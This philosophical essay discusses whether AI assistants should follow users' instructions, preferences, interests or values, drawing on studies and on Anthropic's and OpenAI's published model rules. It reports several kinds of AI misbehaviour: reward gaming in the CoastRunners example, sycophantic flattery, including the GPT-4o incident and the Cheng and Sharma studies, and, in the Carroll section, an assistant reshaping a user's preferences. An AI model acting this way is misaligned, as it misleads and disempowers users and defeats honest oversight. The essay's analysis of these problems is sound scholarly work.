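In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, names six things that a system serving one person could follow. They can give different results even for a simple request. Suppose the commuter asks an assistant to find her the cheapest loan for the new model of car.

| The system follows her | What it might do | Related way of telling wants from interests |
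|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Find the loan with the smallest monthly payment | None, since her words settle the matter |
| Expressed intentions | Find a loan she could actually repay | Correcting a badly worded request |
| Revealed preferences | Show her faster cars, because she lingers over them | Inferring what she prefers from what she chooses |
| Informed preferences | Suggest what she would pick if she knew the running costs | Harsanyi's true preferences, Railton's informed self |
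| Interests | Protect her savings, health and free time | Doyal and Gough's basic needs, Nussbaum's list |
| Values | Do what she or her society thinks right | Public standards such as Scanlon's |

Gabriel finds something wrong with nearly all of these. A system that takes instructions literally resembles the god who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel also mentions an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. Following the commuter's intentions would avoid such results, since she obviously meant a loan she could repay. But her intention may rest on a mistake, for instance about how much the car costs to run.

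Revealed preferences are a worse guide. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any behaviour fits many different sets of wants, and a person's choices show little about what she would want in situations she rarely meets, such as emergencies. Even if a system inferred her preferences accurately, they would include some that harm her, some about how other people should live, and some she formed because she had no better options. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, although developers still rely heavily on what people click and choose.

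If developers use informed preferences instead, they have to put what Gabriel calls a corrective lens over the preferences they observe, and they can't learn from observation how strong to make it. Fully informed people can also still want to hurt themselves or others. Gabriel thinks that serving people's interests avoids both problems. He argues that people disagree less about well-being than about which ends are rational, and that most would accept that it includes health, shelter, education, autonomy and friendship. That is probably right, and it is reason enough to condemn a loan that would leave the commuter unable to pay her rent. It helps much less if she can easily afford the car, because her health and shelter are then safe and her critics disagree about what else "flourishing" includes.

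Gabriel himself prefers values, in the form of principles that can combine the other goals. An assistant might, for example, do whatever its user asks unless this would harm somebody else. Because people hold different moral beliefs, he wants developers to look for fair principles that most people could endorse rather than for the true moral theory. Rawls and Scanlon took much the same approach, and it has the same limit here. A principle that everyone accepts can require the assistant to consider the people on the residential street, but it may not be enough to determine whether the car will do the commuter any good.

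*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's idea of values is too vague to put into practice. It defines a person's values as the criteria they choose by, excluding those that are only a means to something else. An assistant could then ask the commuter what she was looking for when she decided to drive. If she wanted an hour in which nobody asked her for anything, it could suggest the quiet carriage of the train. In answering, she herself separates what she cares about from what currently supplies it, much as writers on need separate needs from their satisfiers. But the definition does not require a criterion to be good. If she chooses cars by how much they impress the neighbours, and cares about this for its own sake, then impressing the neighbours is one of her values.

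### What users like and what serves them

This would matter little in practice if people's momentary and considered preferences usually agreed. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do. They built programs that recommended things to read in real time, some based on a person's actual preferences and others on the preferences that person would ideally have. They tested these programs in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people.

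People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on their ideal preferences. But they felt better off, were more likely to think their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. A company that counted only clicks would have picked the program its users valued less.

The researchers used the users' own verdict as the standard, so they needed no theory of what people ought to read. But users gave that verdict soon after reading, and they can feel that an hour was well spent without having benefited from it. An ideal preference can also be badly informed. A man may ideally want to read more about a miracle diet, and the commuter may think that ideally she would care more about her car.

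Some researchers would rather observe people's behaviour for longer than ask about their ideals. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that developers could move a program from people's "wants" towards their "shoulds" by training it on behaviour over a longer period. This would reveal the conflict in a smoker who buys cigarettes on Friday and nicotine patches on Monday, but would find none in someone who smokes contentedly for forty years. The same article suggests training programs on people who decide better or are in a better state, such as safer drivers or happier users. Accident records can identify the safer drivers, but choosing happier users as the model assumes that others should aim for happiness. By that standard, the contented citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* would also be excellent models.

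A recommender of this kind can only choose among things that somebody else has written. An AI assistant writes its own replies, so it can also please people by flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people who got advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters or agrees too readily, with people whose assistant was not sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic assistant were significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Yet in both studies that asked, they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

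Here the standard was the person's willingness to make peace, which involves a value judgment. Making peace is sometimes a bad idea, for example with a brother who keeps stealing from you, and then a person who loses interest in repairing the relationship has lost nothing. Cheng and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or to consider that person's point of view (p < 0.001 for each). This strengthens the case against flattery, though it is a possible, unconfirmed explanation of the main result. If it is right, the flattered people were deciding without information they would have wanted, and Harsanyi could object to that without any view about whether people should be peaceable.

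Both of these studies were experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead searched 1.5 million ordinary consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could disempower the user. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting him, or told him emphatically how exceptional he was. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on somebody the user knew, or wrote an entire delicate personal message that the user then apparently sent word for word.

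Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but that would still mean up to a thousand cases a day for every million daily conversations. These cases were considerably more common when people talked about relationships or how to live. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment also became more common over time. As in the experiments, users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential.

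The examples suggest a standard with several parts: whether people's beliefs are accurate, whether their moral judgments are their own, and whether they speak and act for themselves. Accuracy is the easiest part to defend, since someone who wrongly thinks his neighbours are plotting against him will make decisions he would regret if he knew the truth. The others are harder to apply. People have always asked more eloquent friends to write their letters, and many were right to. A researcher can't decide when such help weakens a person without a view about how much people should do for themselves. That is a value judgment, like the one Doyal and Gough relied on when they asked for critical autonomy. The study also measured only potential effects, and did not follow up with users to learn whether a message ended a friendship or saved one.

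The ratings matter because developers train these systems on people's preferences. If users prefer flattery, an assistant trained on their preferences will tend to flatter them more. OpenAI had a problem of this sort in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the case as an example of the gap between what developers promise and how their models behave, since OpenAI's published rules forbade sycophancy.

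These findings resemble the results on TikTok, which many students used while wishing that nobody did. But unlike those students, the flattered user doesn't see that anything is wrong, so asking how satisfied he is will not reveal the problem.

### A system that changes what people want

An assistant that talks to somebody every day may change that person's preferences as well as serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this mathematically, starting with a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions. A system in state *s* takes an action *a*, which leads to a new state *s′*, and a reward function scores how good the step was.

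Usually the reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues add a label, θ, for the person's current preferences and write the reward as R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The system's actions can change θ, so the same step can get different rewards depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

A small example shows what follows. Suppose an assistant chooses what the commuter watches on three evenings, and that she starts out content with her old car. If it shows her the news each evening, she stays content. If it shows her car reviews, she becomes an enthusiast by the second evening and remains one. Her two selves value an evening like this:

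| | An evening of news | An evening of car reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Content with her old car | 6 | 2 |
| Car enthusiast | 1 | 9 |

The developers want the assistant to choose whatever is best for her. Her earlier self scores three evenings of news at 18 and three of car reviews at 6, so by those scores the assistant should leave her as she is. Once she has become a car enthusiast, she scores the news at 3 and the reviews at 27, so she is glad of the change.

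Letting her judge each evening by the preferences she has that evening may seem fairer, but it can reward the assistant for changing those preferences. Over three evenings, the news scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. The reviews score 2 on the first evening, when she is still content, and 9 on each of the others, which makes 20. By this measure, the assistant should turn her into an enthusiast. Over two evenings it should not, since the news would score 12 and the reviews 11. The longer the period over which it adds up her satisfaction, the more it gains by first giving her a taste that is easy to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to manipulate her. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change.

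The developers could trust whichever self she ends up as, but that would approve any influence thorough enough to make her grateful for it, which is the result Marcuse's origin test was meant to prevent. They could trust her earlier self, whom the assistant has not yet influenced, though many advertisers may already have done so. Or they could allow an influence only if both selves approve of it, in which case she would watch the news.

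Suppose the assistant offers her Trollope's novels instead of car reviews, and the scores are the same. At first the novels bore her, and later she loves them. If the developers let her earlier self decide, or require both selves to agree, the assistant may never introduce her to Trollope. If they let her later self decide, they have to allow the car reviews too. Because the scores are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish teaching from advertising.

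Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural ways to define alignment when preferences change, and found this difficulty in all of them. Each definition may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too averse to risk to be practical. They say such trade-offs seem inherent in choosing any objective. Eight definitions are not all the possible ones, but a ninth would have to consider something besides the scores, such as whether the system deceived her, whether she agreed to the change beforehand, or whether Trollope is better for her than cars. The first two involve value judgments about how people may influence each other, and only the last is likely to require a view of what human beings are for.

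Adding 2 to 9 also makes sense only if the content commuter and the enthusiast measure satisfaction on the same scale. If the enthusiast merely uses bigger numbers, as some people give every film nine out of ten, then the case for changing the commuter's tastes comes only from how the two assign numbers.

### Standards for the assistant's role

Some researchers conclude that AI systems should aim at something other than preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) attributes three assumptions to most work in the field: that preferences adequately represent people's values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people. The paper calls this the preferentist approach.

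Much of their criticism concerns expected utility theory, under which a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value. They draw on arguments that people can be rational without obeying the theory, as Savage might have been when his choices broke the rules of his own theory. They also point out that the theory sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so someone can maximise expected utility while pursuing cruelty or counting blades of grass.

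"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than preferences. It says everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards, which could differ between systems. A car dealer's assistant might be free to praise the new model, while a financial adviser's would have to mention the total cost of the loan.

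This idea is attractive partly because developers could apply it without deciding whether the commuter truly needs the car. The adviser's assistant does its job properly if it tells her the cost, whether or not the car is good for her. People who hold opposed views of human nature might well agree on that rule, since even people with unlimited wants don't like to overpay.

But the standards for many roles assume a view of what is good for the people served. We can say what a doctor should do because we think patients need to be healthy. A general-purpose assistant has no such settled purpose. It may help one user with tax returns and another with a divorce, and the people negotiating its standards would have to decide how much weight it should give to what happens to these users. That would reopen the question of what is good for a person, though more people would now be involved in answering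 it.

Negotiation also takes time, and the people with a stake in a widely used assistant will never all meet. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use approximations of the agreement people would reach that take fewer resources. It says that aiming at agreement avoids "domination", meaning one party imposing its view on the others. Real agreement would avoid this, but an estimate of what people would agree to is less safe, because whoever makes the estimate is answering for them.

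These difficulties give some support to keeping to preferences. The best reason for doing so is that the developer would otherwise decide what is good for users, and this reason holds even if a person's preferences don't determine what is good for her. A developer knows very little about the commuter's life, and a mistake in its view of the good would affect all its users in the same way. It also has products to sell, and might easily persuade itself that people need more of them. MacIntyre's question about the right to say what others need applies with more force to a company than it did to Marcuse, who had no control over people like the commuter.

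But following a person's preference guards against paternalism only if the system hasn't tampered with that preference. Letting the commuter decide gives her little protection if the assistant spent the previous evenings making her an enthusiast. She also can't protect herself from flattery by giving bad answers bad ratings if the flattery makes her rate them highly. She needs both a rule that she has the final say over her own life and limits on how the system may influence what she says. Neither requires a claim about the human essence, but somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

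### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their assistants to do

Two of the largest developers have published rules that attempt something like this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) serves a similar purpose for the models behind ChatGPT. Both companies admit that their models don't always live up to these documents.

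OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision on ordinary requests to the user. OpenAI wants a model to push back politely if it can reasonably infer that a request goes against the user's best interests, and then to respect what the user decides. Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, underlying goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is poor, Claude may say so, but should then try to fix it the programmer's way.

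If the commuter asked for a car loan, either assistant should probably mention the total cost and then help her find a loan. In Gabriel's terms, both companies have their assistants follow her intentions while paying some attention to her interests. Neither company tells its assistant to decide whether her need for the car is a true one.

The companies also have to decide whose wishes count, because other businesses build products on their models. OpenAI gives these businesses' instructions more authority than the user's. In one of its examples, a shop has told its assistant not to mention other stores, so when a customer asks about a competitor's product, the assistant offers the shop's own. A commuter who asked a car dealer's assistant where to find a cheaper second-hand car could likewise expect to be offered one of the dealer's. Anthropic also lets businesses restrict what Claude will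 discuss, but says users are entitled to some things a business can't take away. It also distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider. The families on the residential street would be in the second group.

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company or for other providers of language models. If someone short of money asks whether to upgrade from the free plan, the model should tell them the free plan may be enough. This rule addresses the kind of influence that worried Galbraith, but only where the seller is a language model provider, so a car dealer may still use its assistant to sell cars.

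The two documents differ more over reliance on the assistant. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. This is close to the informed-preference test and has the same uncertainty about how much reflection is enough. Anthropic adds that Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

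OpenAI took a firmer line in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has "root" authority, so users can't override it. Suppose a widower says, after careful thought, that he would rather spend his evenings talking to the assistant than to anyone at his club. Under Anthropic's reflection test, his answer seems to count in favour of the arrangement, though under its concern for his genuine interest it might not. OpenAI's rule discourages the assistant from promoting the arrangement, however carefully he has thought about it. OpenAI may be right about most lonely people, since many of them would probably be better off with company, but here it puts its view of a user's interest above his considered wish.

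In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that it wants to serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. It therefore tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom. It says that people often regard flattery and manipulation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and support for a person's growth as a sign of real care. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, defended this approach in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She granted that people disagree about ethics, but said that they have a good deal in common across cultures, such as disliking manipulation and liking people who look out for them "without being paternalistic".

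Askell's empirical claim about humans is plausible but rather general. Hardly anyone likes manipulation, but a woman in a closed religious community might see her elders' close supervision as ordinary kindness, while a student in San Francisco would call it paternalism. An article in Lawfare objects that Anthropic's list of values, which includes privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing, reflects the outlook of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. The list does lean that way. Surveys could establish how far people elsewhere share that outlook, but not whether they should.

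More surprisingly, OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that users care at least a little about "self-actualization", as well as about being kind, finding out what is true and seeing humanity do well. Self-actualisation was the top of Maslow's hierarchy, and the idea is close to Macpherson's view of people as developers of their capacities. OpenAI's summaries of its later revisions, the latest from August 2026, list no change to this assumption.

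OpenAI uses this assumption as a model of the chooser, a guess about what people probably want when they haven't said, and not as an essence claim. An assistant has to give it up if a user shows that it doesn't fit, and may never use it to override an instruction. But the guess is made before the assistant knows the user, and a different guess would sometimes lead to different advice. If the commuter asks for ideas for a free Saturday, an assistant with OpenAI's default might suggest a drawing class, while one that assumed a weak preference for acquiring things might tell her about a sale at the car dealer's. She could correct either assistant, but people planning a Saturday seldom think to explain their beliefs about the purpose of human life.
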